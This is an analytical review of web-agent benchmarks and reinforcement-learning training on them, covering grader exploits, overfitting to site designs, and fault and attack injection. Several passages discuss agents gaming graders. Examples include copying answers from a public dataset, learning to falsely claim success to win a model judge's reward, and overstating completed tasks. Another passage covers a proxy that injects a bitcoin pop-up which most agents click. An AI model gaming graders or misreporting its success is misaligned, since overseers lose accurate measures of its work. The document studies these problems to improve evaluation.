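*WebArena Verified* describes the faults it repaired as part of "normal benchmark maturation rather than flaws in the paradigm", while Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks "must be secure by design". The *WebArena Verified* team audited tasks and answers to find places where the grader misjudges an honest attempt, whereas Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to find places where a dishonest attempt could pass.

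The repair loop on WebArena somewhat supports the maturation view, because ordinary code changes removed every exploit BenchJack could find. The same approach failed on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where most tasks were still hackable after repairs. A benchmark whose agent shares a machine with its grader needs a different structure, which it won't get just by maturing.

The view that benchmarks mature through gradual repair is weaker for benchmarks that developers use for tuning, because tuning can find new errors faster than users report them. Wang and colleagues therefore want benchmark makers to attack their own graders before release. Their checklist of 30 questions includes some tests that take very little effort, such as running an agent that gives an empty answer to every task. If that agent scores any points, the makers should find out why.

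Making a grader harder to cheat can also make it unfair to honest agents. The checklist advises benchmark makers to require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers, which would stop many wrongful passes but could again fail correct answers because of their date format. *WebArena Verified* avoids much of this problem by standardising the data before comparing it, so the match can be strict about content while allowing differences in format.

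Wang and colleagues audited the original WebArena, so their results don't show how hackable the repaired edition is. The repaired edition no longer uses the loose text matching, and its software can give the agent only the instruction, the starting address and the task's identifiers. But the full dataset is public on Hugging Face, the site where the HAL team caught agents looking up answers. Testers who give the agent unrestricted internet access would have to rely on it not to look up the answers there.

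Checking the final answer will not catch an agent that looks up the answer, because the answer it copies is correct. The tester has to read the log to see where the answer came from. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists log review first among its recommendations and says that reviewing logs also reveals simpler problems, such as broken tools and faulty tasks.

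## Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own sites

An agent rewarded according to a grader's verdicts learns to repeat whatever the grader passed, including anything it passed by mistake. Two projects trained small open models this way on WebArena's own sites. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took the reward from a trained model judge, while *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) took it from WebArena's rule-based graders. Untuned, Llama-3.1-8B passes fewer than 10% of the test tasks, but both projects trained a version that passed more than 40%.

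### WebArena-Lite

Both projects used WebArena-Lite, which *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced. The paper selected 165 representative WebArena tasks for testing, refined them and left out tasks that span several sites. It also introduced a training set for the same sites. Five of the benchmark's makers wrote roughly 40 task prototypes with blanks for the items, and a script to carry out each one. Running the scripts with different items produced 1,186 training examples, each with an instruction, a record of the actions and a grader.

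### How WebRL works

WebRL first trains the model to imitate the 1,186 demonstrations. The imitating model then attempts the training tasks, and the ones it fails go on a list. After that, training runs in eight phases, each with the same steps:

1. GPT-4o writes new tasks modelled on the failed ones. A second network, the critic, estimates the agent's chance of success on each and keeps those between 0.05 and 0.75. GPT-4o removes any that are impossible on WebArena's sites, until 500 tasks remain.
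2. The agent attempts the 500 tasks.
3. A model judge reads the instruction, the agent's actions and the code of the final page, and answers "YES" or "NO". The new tasks need a judge because nobody has written rules for grading them.
4. Training updates the agent and the critic on these attempts and on some earlier successes. It uses only those old actions that the agent finds neither too familiar nor too surprising.
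5. New successes go into the store of old ones, and newly failed tasks go on the list.

The update in step 4 keeps the agent close to π_ref, its policy from the previous phase. For an action a on page s, the critic's estimates give an advantage A, which measures how much better the attempt went with that action than expected. Training minimises the average of

(β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − A)².

This is zero when the action's new probability is its old one times e^(A/β), so β controls how much a single result changes that probability. For A = 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.1 if β is 1, but about 22,000 if β is 0.01, which would make almost any action near certain. Qi and colleagues found that the agent performed worse with β = 0.01, because it overfitted to the latest data.

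They also trained an agent with a standard policy-gradient method, without this constraint or the store of old successes. The agent quickly overfitted to each phase's tasks and scored below its starting point throughout. An agent can evidently overfit to tasks even when the test uses the same websites.

### How WebAgent-R1 works

Wei and colleagues use neither generated tasks nor a trained judge. After the same kind of imitation stage, their agent practises on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the test set. For each task, several copies of the agent start from the same page and work independently. WebArena's grader gives each attempt i a reward r_i of 1 or 0, and the software compares it with the rest of the group:

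A_i = (r_i − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, for example, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from the task. This may be why the imitation stage matters so much. When Wei and colleagues skipped it, their smallest model started at 6.1% and got slightly worse with training, and they suspect it rarely earned a reward.

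| Success on WebArena-Lite (%) | Untuned | Start of reinforcement learning | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 20.6 | 42.4 |
| WebRL, GLM-4-9B | 6.1 | 22.4 | 43.0 |
| WebRL, Llama-3.1-70B | 12.7 | 23.0 | 49.1 |
| WebAgent-R1, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1 | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| WebAgent-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5 | Released WebRL model | 44.8 |

With 165 tasks, each score near 40% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so chance can't explain WebRL's gain of about 22 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

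The last row is easy to misread. Wei and colleagues report a rise from 8.5% to 44.8% in their abstract, but they explain in an appendix that this run began from the model that the WebRL team had released. If that was the finished model, Wei and colleagues' training added only 2.4 points, or four tasks, with success rising from 31.1% to 44.4% in the shop and falling from 63.2% to 47.4% on the forum. Each site has at most a few dozen test tasks, so some of these changes are probably noise.

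### What the test tasks hold out

The 165 test tasks were not in the training set, but they used the same sites, with the same data and layout. Apart from grading error, the scores therefore estimate T2, the success rate on unseen tasks on the same sites. This is a stricter test than a leaderboard score on all 812 tasks, which developers may have used for tuning.

The test tasks may not be very new to the agent, because many WebArena tasks share a template. If the 647 training tasks and 165 test tasks had been split at random, a test task from a three-task template would have had a 96% chance of having at least one other task from that template in training. An agent could then practise finding the best-selling products for one month and be tested on another month. WebRL's generated tasks also stay close to the tasks they are based on, because WebRL prompts GPT-4o to reuse the names of places,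 users and products where possible.

The prompt also contains knowledge of the sites. Wei and colleagues give their agent three sample actions: clicking "Reports" in the left sidebar, choosing "Month" as the period and typing 01/01/2023 as the start date. These are most of the steps for finding the best-selling products of January 2023. In their published example of the agent completing that task, its first action copies the first sample exactly, including the element number, 7. If every reset gives the link the same number, the agent could pick the right link by copying the sample, though it may well have found the link by reading the page. The untuned models had these samples too, so the samples don't explain the gain from training.

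Practice on these sites appears to raise scores a lot. Gan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 passed 30.9% of the 165 tasks, well below the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Hardly anyone would expect GPT-5.5, a much newer model, to do worse on websites that were new to both.

But the harness could account for some of the difference. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.9% to 36.9% when Wei and colleagues told it to think before each action. The agent in *WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reached 63% without any model training, although it explored the sites beforehand and took notes on how they worked.

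### Before and after on other websites

Both papers tested only on WebArena's sites, so neither gives scores on other websites before and after training. It is unclear whether anyone else has run these models elsewhere. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WebRL team released its trained models but the WebAgent-R1 team did not. Outsiders could therefore make the before-and-after comparison for WebRL by testing its model and the untuned Llama on live sites.

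The closest figures come from *NNetNav* (2024), whose developers also started from Llama-3.1-8B but trained it only by imitation. They made separate versions from demonstrations on WebArena's sites, on live sites and on both:

| Success rate (%) | WebArena | WebVoyager (live sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Trained on WebArena's sites | 16.3 | 28.1 |
| Trained on live sites | 9.5 | 35.2 |
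| Trained on both | 14.9 | 34.1 |

*NNetNav* describes the transfer from WebArena to live sites as poor, because the model trained on WebArena's sites scored 7.1 points lower on WebVoyager than the model trained on live sites. That difference is probably real, since its standard error is about 2.6 points if the evaluation used all 643 tasks. But training on WebArena's sites raised success on live sites by 23.7 points, about three quarters of the 30.8 points gained by training on live sites. It raised the WebArena score by only 15.3 points. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and grading, but tuning on a fixed set of sites clearly improved performance on other sites.

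This result may not carry over to WebRL. The untrained model was so weak that much of its improvement may have come from learning to issue valid commands, a skill that applies to any website. WebRL's agent learns those basics by imitation before reinforcement learning begins, so more of what it learns afterwards could be specific to WebArena. Reinforcement learning also rewards any shortcut that passes, whereas imitation can teach only what is in the demonstrations.

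How well the training carries over may depend on how similar the new sites are to the training sites. *Go-Browse* (2025) reports that agents trained on WebArena's sites continued to do well on Online-Mind2Web websites that resembled the ones they had explored. But on websites unlike WebArena's, a model trained with the *NNetNav* method did better than the *Go-Browse* model of the same size.

*RMSWeb* (2026) reports scores from before and after reinforcement learning on live sites. Its 8-billion-parameter agent improved from 82.7% to 86.4% on WebVoyager and from 59.4% to 66.4% on Online-Mind2Web. Measuring the change in the gap between training and test scores would also require the agent's scores on the training tasks. Since a model judge graded the tests, people would have to review some attempts to show that the agent hadn't simply become better at satisfying judges.

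### What a faulty judge does to training

Because a judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, so does the share of false rewards in training. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and its judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. In 100 attempts, the judge rewards 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so half of the rewarded attempts are failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, only a tenth of the rewards are false. In general, if the success rate is s and the judge accepts a share a of successes and f of failures, the false share of the rewards is

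f(1 − s)/(as + f(1 − s)).

The judge does the most damage at the start of training, when the agent is weakest. WebRL's judge agreed with Qi and colleagues' hand labels on 79.4% of 100 attempts. If it misjudged successes and failures equally often, about half of its rewards would go to failed attempts when the agent's success rate was 20.6%, and about a quarter when it was 42.4%.

But wrongful passes and wrongful rejections may not be equally common, and the published accuracy doesn't show how many of each there were. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, a judge that rejected everything would also be 80% accurate, but the agent would learn nothing from it. If the judge's errors were all wrongful passes, the agent would train on many failed attempts marked as successes.

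Random errors do less harm than these shares suggest. Some methods, including the one in *WebGym* (2026), train the agent to imitate its own rewarded attempts. If half of those attempts are real successes, imitating them exactly would raise the success rate from 10% to 50%, and another round with the same judge would raise it to 90%. Real training is much slower, but the reward still favors real successes as long as the judge's errors are random and it is more likely to accept a success than a failure.

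Comparing attempts within a group, as WebAgent-R1 does, can give a single false pass a lot of influence. If all eight attempts at a hard task fail and the grader wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. If four of the eight really succeed, each gets only +1. Training therefore amplifies the grader's mistakes most on tasks the agent can't yet do.

### Why claiming success can pay

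When a judge's errors favour a particular habit, they don't cancel out over many attempts as random errors do. Suppose the judge above accepts 10% of failures when the agent admits that it failed, but 30% when the agent claims success. An honest agent with a 10% success rate then earns an average reward of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If it completes the same tasks but always claims success, it earns 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Because claiming success doubles the reward, training reinforces it, for the same reason that it favoured clicking the first result in the toy shop.

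An agent could even stop working and claim success immediately, which earns 0.30, still more than the honest agent's 0.18. Honest work with success rate s earns 0.1 + 0.8s, so training favours it only on tasks where s is above 25%. On harder tasks, training favours the empty claim. The outcome could depend on whether the agent learns to do the task before it learns to claim success without doing it.

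The assumption that judges accept such claims is realistic, since Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge tended to accept false statements in the agents' final answers. WebRL's critic discards tasks with an estimated chance of success below 5%, but this may not protect against the problem because the critic learns from the judge's verdicts. If the judge often accepts empty claims on an impossible task, the critic will come to rate the task as achievable and keep it.

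A judge can catch false claims more reliably if it has evidence that the agent didn't write. In Yang and colleagues' *OpenWebRL*, the browser reports the effect of each action, such as a new tab opening or the page failing to scroll. The judge reads these reports along with recent screenshots and the agent's final answer. An attempt earns a positive reward only if the judge passes it and the agent's output follows the required format. Measuring how much the reports help would require training two agents, one with the reports in the judge's input and one without, and having people count each agent's false claims.

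### Looking for reward hacking in the trained agents

WebRL and WebAgent-R1 report no cases of reward hacking, but they also don't report a systematic search for it. Qi and colleagues came closest when they labelled 100 attempts by hand. They published only the judge's overall accuracy, so its 20 or so mistakes could be mostly failures marked as successes or mostly successes marked as failures.

WebRL's design provides some evidence against severe reward hacking. A model judge gave the rewards in training, but WebArena's rules graded the test, so the agent's test score would not have doubled if it had mainly learned to fool the judge. The check isn't fully independent, though, because Qi and colleagues trained the judge on about 12,200 attempts labelled by rule-based graders. A judge trained on labels from rules that accept a four-word forum post may accept it too.

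WebAgent-R1 lacks even this check, because the same kind of rules graded both its training and its test. Some of its gain could come from learning to write answers in the form the grader accepts. This might account for several points, judging by the correct answers from GPT-5.5 that the grader rejected.

Agents running in parallel could also be rewarded for each other's work. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), WebAgent-R1's setup lets several agents use one copy of a website at the same time, which can cause interference and unstable training. Suppose one agent posts a question on the forum and another does nothing. If the grader checks only the newest post, it could pass both. The second agent's reward would mostly add noise, since it wouldn't depend on anything that agent did, but it could also teach the agent to stop early.

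Wei and colleagues found that the number of actions per attempt first rose and then fell, which they interpret as the agent becoming more efficient. An agent that had found shortcuts would produce the same curve, so we can't tell from the training curves which happened. Reading a sample of rewarded attempts from early and late in training would show which it was, and whether the share of false rewards was rising.

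Qi and colleagues report that agents trained only to imitate demonstrations often scrolled down repeatedly when a task involved a table in the shop's administration panel. Reinforcement learning reduced these loops, because endless scrolling never earned a reward. Training with a reward can therefore remove bad habits as well as create them, depending on which habits still earn the reward.

More recent projects no longer train only on WebArena. *OpAgent* (2026), for instance, describes training on both WebArena and live websites, with rewards for the outcome and for individual steps. A trick that works only on WebArena's shopping site earns less reward in this mixture, but the step rewards give the agent another set of rewards to exploit.

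In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent without having it visit websites. A language model predicts the page that would follow each action, and a model also determines whether the agent completed the task. An agent trained this way could earn rewards by reaching pages that no real site would show. To keep training stable, Ding and colleagues mix in recorded demonstrations from real websites. They report improved scores on WebArena and WebVoyager, so at least some of what their agent learned from predicted pages also works on real ones.

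## Changed pages and faulty connections

The WebRL and WebAgent-R1 teams trained and tested their agents on the same copies of WebArena's sites, so their scores can't show how much worse the agents would have done after a redesign. Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured this in *TIMEWARP*, using sites they built for the purpose. They trained agents on one version of each site, then compared them with untrained agents on that version and on five others.

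### Three sites in six versions

TimeWarp consists of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each has six interchangeable interfaces to the same data. The first five imitate web design from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth has a minimal design.

The redesigns change the steps an agent has to take as well as the look of the pages. In the oldest encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and long articles have no table of contents. In version 5 of the news site, the agent has to click an icon before it can type a search, and in version 5 of the shop, pop-up advertisements interrupt the agent. The average number of links, buttons and fields on a shop page ranges from 4 to 35, depending on the version.

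The 231 goals are the same in every version. One is to find how many sound bars the shop sells for under $150. Judging from Ishmam and Marino's counts, they used 128 goals for training and kept 103 for testing. Programs check the answers to all but two of the 231. Because the goals, data and grader stay fixed, any difference in an agent's score between versions comes from the interface or from chance. Human testers completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version, although they tried only some of the tasks in all six.

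### Demonstrations from written plans

The agents learned by imitating a stronger model. A recorded list of clicks usually stops working when a site changes, so training on six versions would normally require six sets of demonstrations. Ishmam and Marino avoid most of this work by having people write plans instead:

1. Language models read the goal and its correct answer and draft a plan, such as "search for Biology, then check the related pages".
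2. A person corrects the plan and adds checkpoints while using only one version of the site. The plan must not mention anything specific to that version.
3. GPT-5, acting as the teacher, follows the plan in all six versions. At each step it records its reasoning, its current plan, notes to itself and the action it takes.
4. The grader keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.

In a trial with 20 goals, the plan took a person 27 seconds per goal, compared with almost two minutes for recording a demonstration by hand. The teacher succeeded in 757 of 768 attempts, but only 60 to 70% of the time in small trials without the human corrections.

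The high success rate is less impressive because the teacher already has the answer. The grader checks only the final answer, so it would accept a demonstration in which the teacher repeated the answer without finding it on the site. However, this can't have directly inflated the trained agents' scores, since they receive neither plans nor answers and are tested on new goals.

### What training on one version does

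Ishmam and Marino trained three small open models, which read pages as accessibility trees. One of them, Qwen-3 4B Thinking, writes longer reasoning than the ordinary Qwen-3 4B. The table gives each agent's success rate on the test goals in each version:

| Success rate (%) | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, untrained | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
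| Trained on v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Trained on v5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Trained on v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking, untrained | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 24.9 | 29.5 |
| Trained on v1 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Trained on v5 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 12.9 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 15.9 |
| Trained on v1 to v5 | 33.0 | 30.7 | 35.6 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 27.9 |
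| Llama-3.1 8B, untrained | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trained on v1 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| Trained on v5 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 16.5 |
| Trained on v1 to v5 | 29.1 | 27.9 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 26.2 |

Qwen-3 4B shows overfitting most clearly. Training on version 1 raised its success there by 1 point but lowered it by 9.1 points on version 5. The model without this training would have been the better choice for any site whose design might change substantially.

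Some versions are harder for every agent, so the effect of training is the change from the untrained score. The next table compares that change on the version used for training with the average change on the other five:

| Model and training version | Change on that version (points) | Average change on the others (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, v1 | +1.0 | −5.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-3 4B, v5 | +1.3 | −4.2 | 5.5 |
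| Qwen-3 4B Thinking, v1 | −14.5 | −16.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking, v5 | −6.5 | −14.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, v1 | +17.7 | +12.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, v5 | +13.8 | +14.7 | −0.9 |

On average, tuning on one version of a site produced a gap of about 4.5 points between that version and the rest. This gap directly measures part of what tuning adds to the third term, the loss when an agent leaves the websites it was tuned on, because it covers only redesigns of the same site.

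The gap also grew with the size of the redesign. It averaged 3.2 points between versions 1 and 2 or versions 5 and 4, and 6.7 points between versions 1 and 5. Versions 1 and 5 are about 25 years of web design apart, so an agent used on next year's version of a shop would probably lose less.

With only 103 test goals, each score has a standard error of up to 4 points, so no single row of the second table is strong evidence. The evidence for overfitting is that five of the six differences are positive, and all six are positive when only versions 1 and 5 are compared.

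The Thinking model's results mostly reflect a different problem. After training on version 1, its success rate halved even on that version, so the training damaged the model in general. Ishmam and Marino suggest that imitating GPT-5's reasoning may have interfered with the model's own.

Llama's results show that training can be well worth doing even when it overfits. Untrained Llama could complete almost no tasks, but after training on version 1 it reached 7.1% even on version 5, where it did worst.

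### More versions or richer demonstrations

In Ishmam and Marino's main result, training on all six versions raised Qwen-3 4B's average success rate from 20.4% to 37.7% and Llama's from 0.7% to 27.0%. The agents had trained on every version used in the test, so these figures measure success on new goals but not on new designs.

The training also differed from ordinary imitation in two ways. It used several versions, and it taught the agents to reproduce the teacher's whole response, including its reasoning, plan and notes, where ordinary imitation teaches only the actions. The paper's results can be rearranged to separate the two:

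| Average success over all six versions (%) | Qwen-3 4B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.4 | 0.7 |
| Actions only, v6 | 19.5 | 3.3 |
| Actions only, all six versions | 18.5 | 0.3 |
| Actions and reasoning, all six versions | 27.4 | 23.6 |
| Whole response, v1 | 16.1 | 13.8 |
| Whole response, v5 | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Whole response, v1 to v5 | 31.0 | 26.4 |
| Whole response, all six versions | 37.7 | 27.0 |

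Qwen-3 4B improved only when training combined whole responses with six versions. Training on actions alone from six versions, or on whole responses from one version, left it slightly below its untrained score. Llama gained 13 to 15 points from training on whole responses from a single version, about half of its total improvement, and adding versions produced the rest.

Agents trained only on actions may have done badly partly because they had never practised writing out their reasoning, plan and notes, which Ishmam and Marino asked every agent to do during the test.

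Five versions supplied about 630 demonstrations, compared with about 126 for one version, so some of the gain attributed to variety may come from the extra data. A fair comparison would spread about 126 demonstrations over five versions. Ishmam and Marino varied the number of demonstrations in another experiment, but that experiment doesn't separate the two effects either, because it compared actions from one version with whole responses from six.

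Scores also seem to vary by several points from one training run to the next. Adding the sixth version to the other five raised Qwen-3 4B from 31.0% to 37.7% but lowered the Thinking model from 31.4% to 27.4%. Two experiments that appear to train Qwen-3 4B on the same actions produced scores of 16.5% and 23.3% on version 6.

### Versions and sites the agents had never seen

The agents trained on versions 1 to 5 had never seen version 6. On that version, Qwen-3 4B rose from 23.0% before training to 29.7% after, and Llama rose from 0.8% to 26.2%. The Thinking model fell from 29.5% to 27.9%. So for two of the three models, most of the benefit of training carried over to a new design.

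The three models still gained 3.4 points less on version 6, which they had not trained on, than they did on average across the five training versions. For agents trained on one version, the corresponding shortfall was 5.2 points. Given the noise, these two averages are too close to show that variety reduced overfitting. The extra versions and demonstrations did clearly raise success on every version, including version 6. Version 6 is also a fairly easy test of an unfamiliar design, because it is simple and uncluttered. Holding out version 5, which has pop-ups and a hidden search box, would have been a harder test.

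Ishmam and Marino also count how often an agent completes a goal in one version but fails it in another. This happened for 75% of the goals with the untrained Qwen-3 4B and 64% after training on six versions. The first number sounds like strong evidence that redesigns cause failures, but luck could produce it too. An agent that succeeded at random on 20.4% of its attempts, whatever the version, would show the same inconsistency on about 75% of goals:

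1 − 0.796⁶ − 0.204⁶ ≈ 0.75.

The second number is more informative. At the trained agent's success rate, chance alone would give about 94%, so the agent's results depended much more on the goal and less on the particular attempt.

On WebArena-Lite, agents trained on whole TimeWarp responses clearly outperformed those trained on actions alone. Agents trained first on WebArena-Lite and then on TimeWarp did worse on TimeWarp than those trained only on TimeWarp. Training on other websites therefore didn't replace training on several versions of the same one, at least in this order and with these small models.

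A developer might instead retrain the agent after each redesign. Ishmam and Marino trained agents on version 6 and then on version 1, and the agents became worse at version 6. That wouldn't matter if the site no longer used the old design, but it would matter if the site showed different designs to different visitors.

### Faults between the agent and the site

Testing a tuned agent on an altered site can show that it is fragile, but not that tuning made it fragile, because an untuned agent might fail in the same way. In TimeWarp, for example, vision models were very sensitive to redesigns even without being tuned on the benchmark. Qwen-3 VL 8B completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of the goals, depending on the version of the site, when it worked from screenshots with numbered boxes around the elements. With the accessibility tree, the range was only 19.4% to 27.5%.

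*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tests agents by interfering with the connection. It uses a proxy, a program that passes messages between the browser and the website. The proxy decrypts each response, changes it if the tester wants a fault, and encrypts it again before sending it on. The tester chooses the kind of fault and when it occurs, such as on the third visit to a certain page. The same proxy works on WebArena and on live sites because it requires no changes to the agent or the benchmark.

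Kara and colleagues tested two faults that replace a page with an error message. In a network error, a message about a lost connection appears after a ten-second delay. In a server error, the message says that the website has failed. A person would reload the page in either case. They tested STeP on 660 WebArena tasks, a basic agent on the 112 tasks of REAL (a benchmark of imitation websites), and WebVoyager's agent on that benchmark's 643 tasks, which use live websites. All three agents used GPT-4o.

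| Success rate (%) | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Network error, told to reload | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| Server error, told to reload | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

Network errors cut each agent's successes by at least 70%. On WebArena, STeP usually gave up, and its average attempt fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. WebVoyager's agent took more steps than usual but almost never recovered.

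A short instruction to reload the page after an error restored nearly all of WebVoyager's lost successes. That agent evidently could already recover and needed only to be told to reload. The instruction also helped on WebArena, but on REAL it changed the result by only one or two tasks, which could be chance. The size of the gain for server errors on WebVoyager is uncertain, because the paper reports a gain of 0.25% in its text but a rise from 30% to 41% in its table.

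Tuning on WebArena might lead an agent to give up at the first error. WebArena's pages nearly always load and some of its tasks are impossible, so an agent can earn points by declaring a task infeasible but seldom by reloading a page. However, Kara and colleagues did not compare agents before and after tuning, so their results can't confirm this explanation. STeP also scored only 12.4% without any faults, far below the 33% to 36% its developers reported with GPT-4 Turbo, so something other than the faults was already lowering its score.

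Running WAREX on one of WebRL's released models and on the untuned Llama would test the explanation. If the tuned model lost a larger share of its successes, the tuning would be the cause of the difference.

These drops also don't show how much success an agent would lose in deployment, because that depends on how often faults occur. If a share p of tasks runs into a fault that lowers success from s₀ to s₁, the overall loss is

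p(s₀ − s₁).

If 3% of real tasks had a network error like those in the experiment, WebVoyager's agent would lose 1.2 points overall (0.03 × 40), even though it would fail almost all of the affected tasks.

A third fault delayed the scripts that make buttons and menus work. This did not hurt agents on WebVoyager's live sites, perhaps because those sites load so many scripts that delaying a few made little difference. It hurt them more on the two benchmarks with fewer scripts. The effect also depended on the software that controls the browser. Agents using one tool got worse with delays above 5 seconds, while WebVoyager's agent, which uses another, got worse only with delays above 30 seconds.

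Kara and colleagues also used the proxy to insert hostile content. On REAL, they added a pop-up offering free bitcoin, with a large green "accept" button that led to an unrelated website. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks, GPT-OSS in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. Some agents then continued the original task on the wrong website, for example by searching it for a laptop. The benchmark doesn't normally test for this weakness, because its sites contain nothing an agent has to distrust.

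### One changed condition at a time

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They generated ten websites with 149 tasks and ran eight models on each task in seven conditions. Their score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so it includes credit for unfinished tasks and isn't a success rate.

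| Condition | Average checkpoints passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered site | 54 |
| Clutter and decoys in the page code | 50 |
| Rotated, resized or shifted elements | 46 |
| Actions that fail 35% of the time | 46 |
| Pop-ups | 43 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31 |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | 26 |

The models handled visual disorder and failed actions fairly well, but changing what a click did halved their score. Telling them about the new rule in writing helped some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.0% of checkpoints with the notice and 28.9% without it, while GLM-4.6V scored about 21% either way. Computer science students completed every task in every condition and needed at most about three extra steps on average.

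Bai and colleagues infer that the agents rely on fragile, environment-specific habits. But clicking a button once is correct on almost every website. An agent could have learned this habit from any mixture of sites, so failing to abandon it isn't overfitting to a benchmark. Real sites also rarely make this change, so the steepest drop in the table is the least relevant to ordinary drift. Shifted elements and pop-ups are more realistic changes, and they caused drops of 8 and 11 points.

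The agents also became worse at recognising failure. When buttons required a double click, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, so a user would have little warning that anything had gone wrong.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes an even narrower comparison. Its six Russian-language sites can show the same task with a different version of a single control. For example, to book a train, the agent picks the date from a pop-up calendar in one version and types it into a field in the other. Both versions record the same event when the date is set, and the grader checks those records. The benchmark has 65 original tasks, plus 87 variants based on 25 of them. Seventy variants change one control, 12 change only the colour theme and five change three controls together.

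Emelyanov and colleagues define an agent's sensitivity to a control as its success rate on the original tasks minus its success rate on the variants. They have not published that difference for any agent, because their leaderboard combines the two groups in one score. Any estimate of it would be imprecise, because there are only 25 original tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error across all 25 is 8 percentage points, and it is larger for any single control, which has fewer original tasks.

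The combined scores do show that results depend heavily on the harness. Across five harnesses, GPT-5.6-luna completed between 59.2% and 79.6% of the tasks. In the harness where it did worst, it declared every task finished, which overstated its success by 41 points. In another, it claimed to have finished 63.8% and completed 62.5%. Qwen3.8-27B completed about 75% when it could read the page's elements but 48.0% from screenshots alone. A developer measuring an agent's sensitivity to a calendar or menu would therefore need to keep the harness and the form of the page data fixed, because changes in either could easily hide the effect of the calendar or menu.

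## Training on replicas and testing on live sites

Training on several versions of one site makes an agent better at all of them. Developers can also train an agent on replicas of many websites, hoping that what it learns will work on the real ones.

WebShop was an early test of this idea with a single site. In 2022, Yao, Chen and colleagues built a simulated shop from about 1.18 million Amazon products and trained a small language model to buy items that matched written requests. They then tested it on 100 requests on Amazon and eBay, with no further training, and compared it with a simple program that searched for the request and bought the first result.

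| Requests met in full (%) | Simulated shop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-result program | 9.6 | 19 | 7 |
| Trained agent | 28.7 | 25 | 21 |
| People | 59.6 | 65 | 40 |

The agent's success rates on the real sites have a standard error of about 4 points, so its small drop on Amazon could be chance. It did worse on eBay, but so did the people, which suggests the requests were harder to meet there. The test was easier than ordinary browsing because software converted the real pages into the simulator's plain format, so the agent never had to handle a new layout.

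Buying the first result worked twice as often on Amazon as in the simulator, perhaps because Amazon has a better search engine. A shortcut that fails in a replica can therefore work on the real site.

### How WebHarbor built its replicas

*WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses far more sites. Over about five months, 57 volunteers directed coding agents that built 153 replicas of real websites, including Airbnb, YouTube and Target. Each replica runs offline with its own images and database, and resets in about 7 seconds. About a third of the suite's 3,518 tasks require the agent to log in, which is rare in tests on live sites.

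Nobody can copy all of Amazon, so the tasks determine what each replica contains. This creates an obvious risk of shortcuts. If a replica stocks only the products its tasks mention, an agent can find the right one without reading. The WebHarbor team therefore gave its coding agents written instructions for checking every task:

- Run the natural search for the task and look for the answer before opening any item's page. Remove answers that appear in names, snippets or result counts, and change any sort order that puts the right item first.
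- Keep one to three items that meet the request, and add at least five plausible ones that each fail a single requirement, such as the size or the price.
- Make sure that the list, the item's page and the account history agree with each other.

The second rule limits how often blind clicking succeeds. With three matching items and five near misses, an agent that picks at random succeeds 37.5% of the time. In the toy shop, reading would then be the better strategy whenever it succeeds more often than that. A search engine may still list the matching items first, so the first check also matters.

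Human reviewers then compared each replica with the original and carried out every task. A site usually went through two or three rounds of review, each lasting one to two hours. In a pilot study of 26 replicas, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. *WebHarbor* doesn't report how many leaked answers the checks found. It also doesn't report an attack like BenchJack's, which would show how many shortcuts survived.

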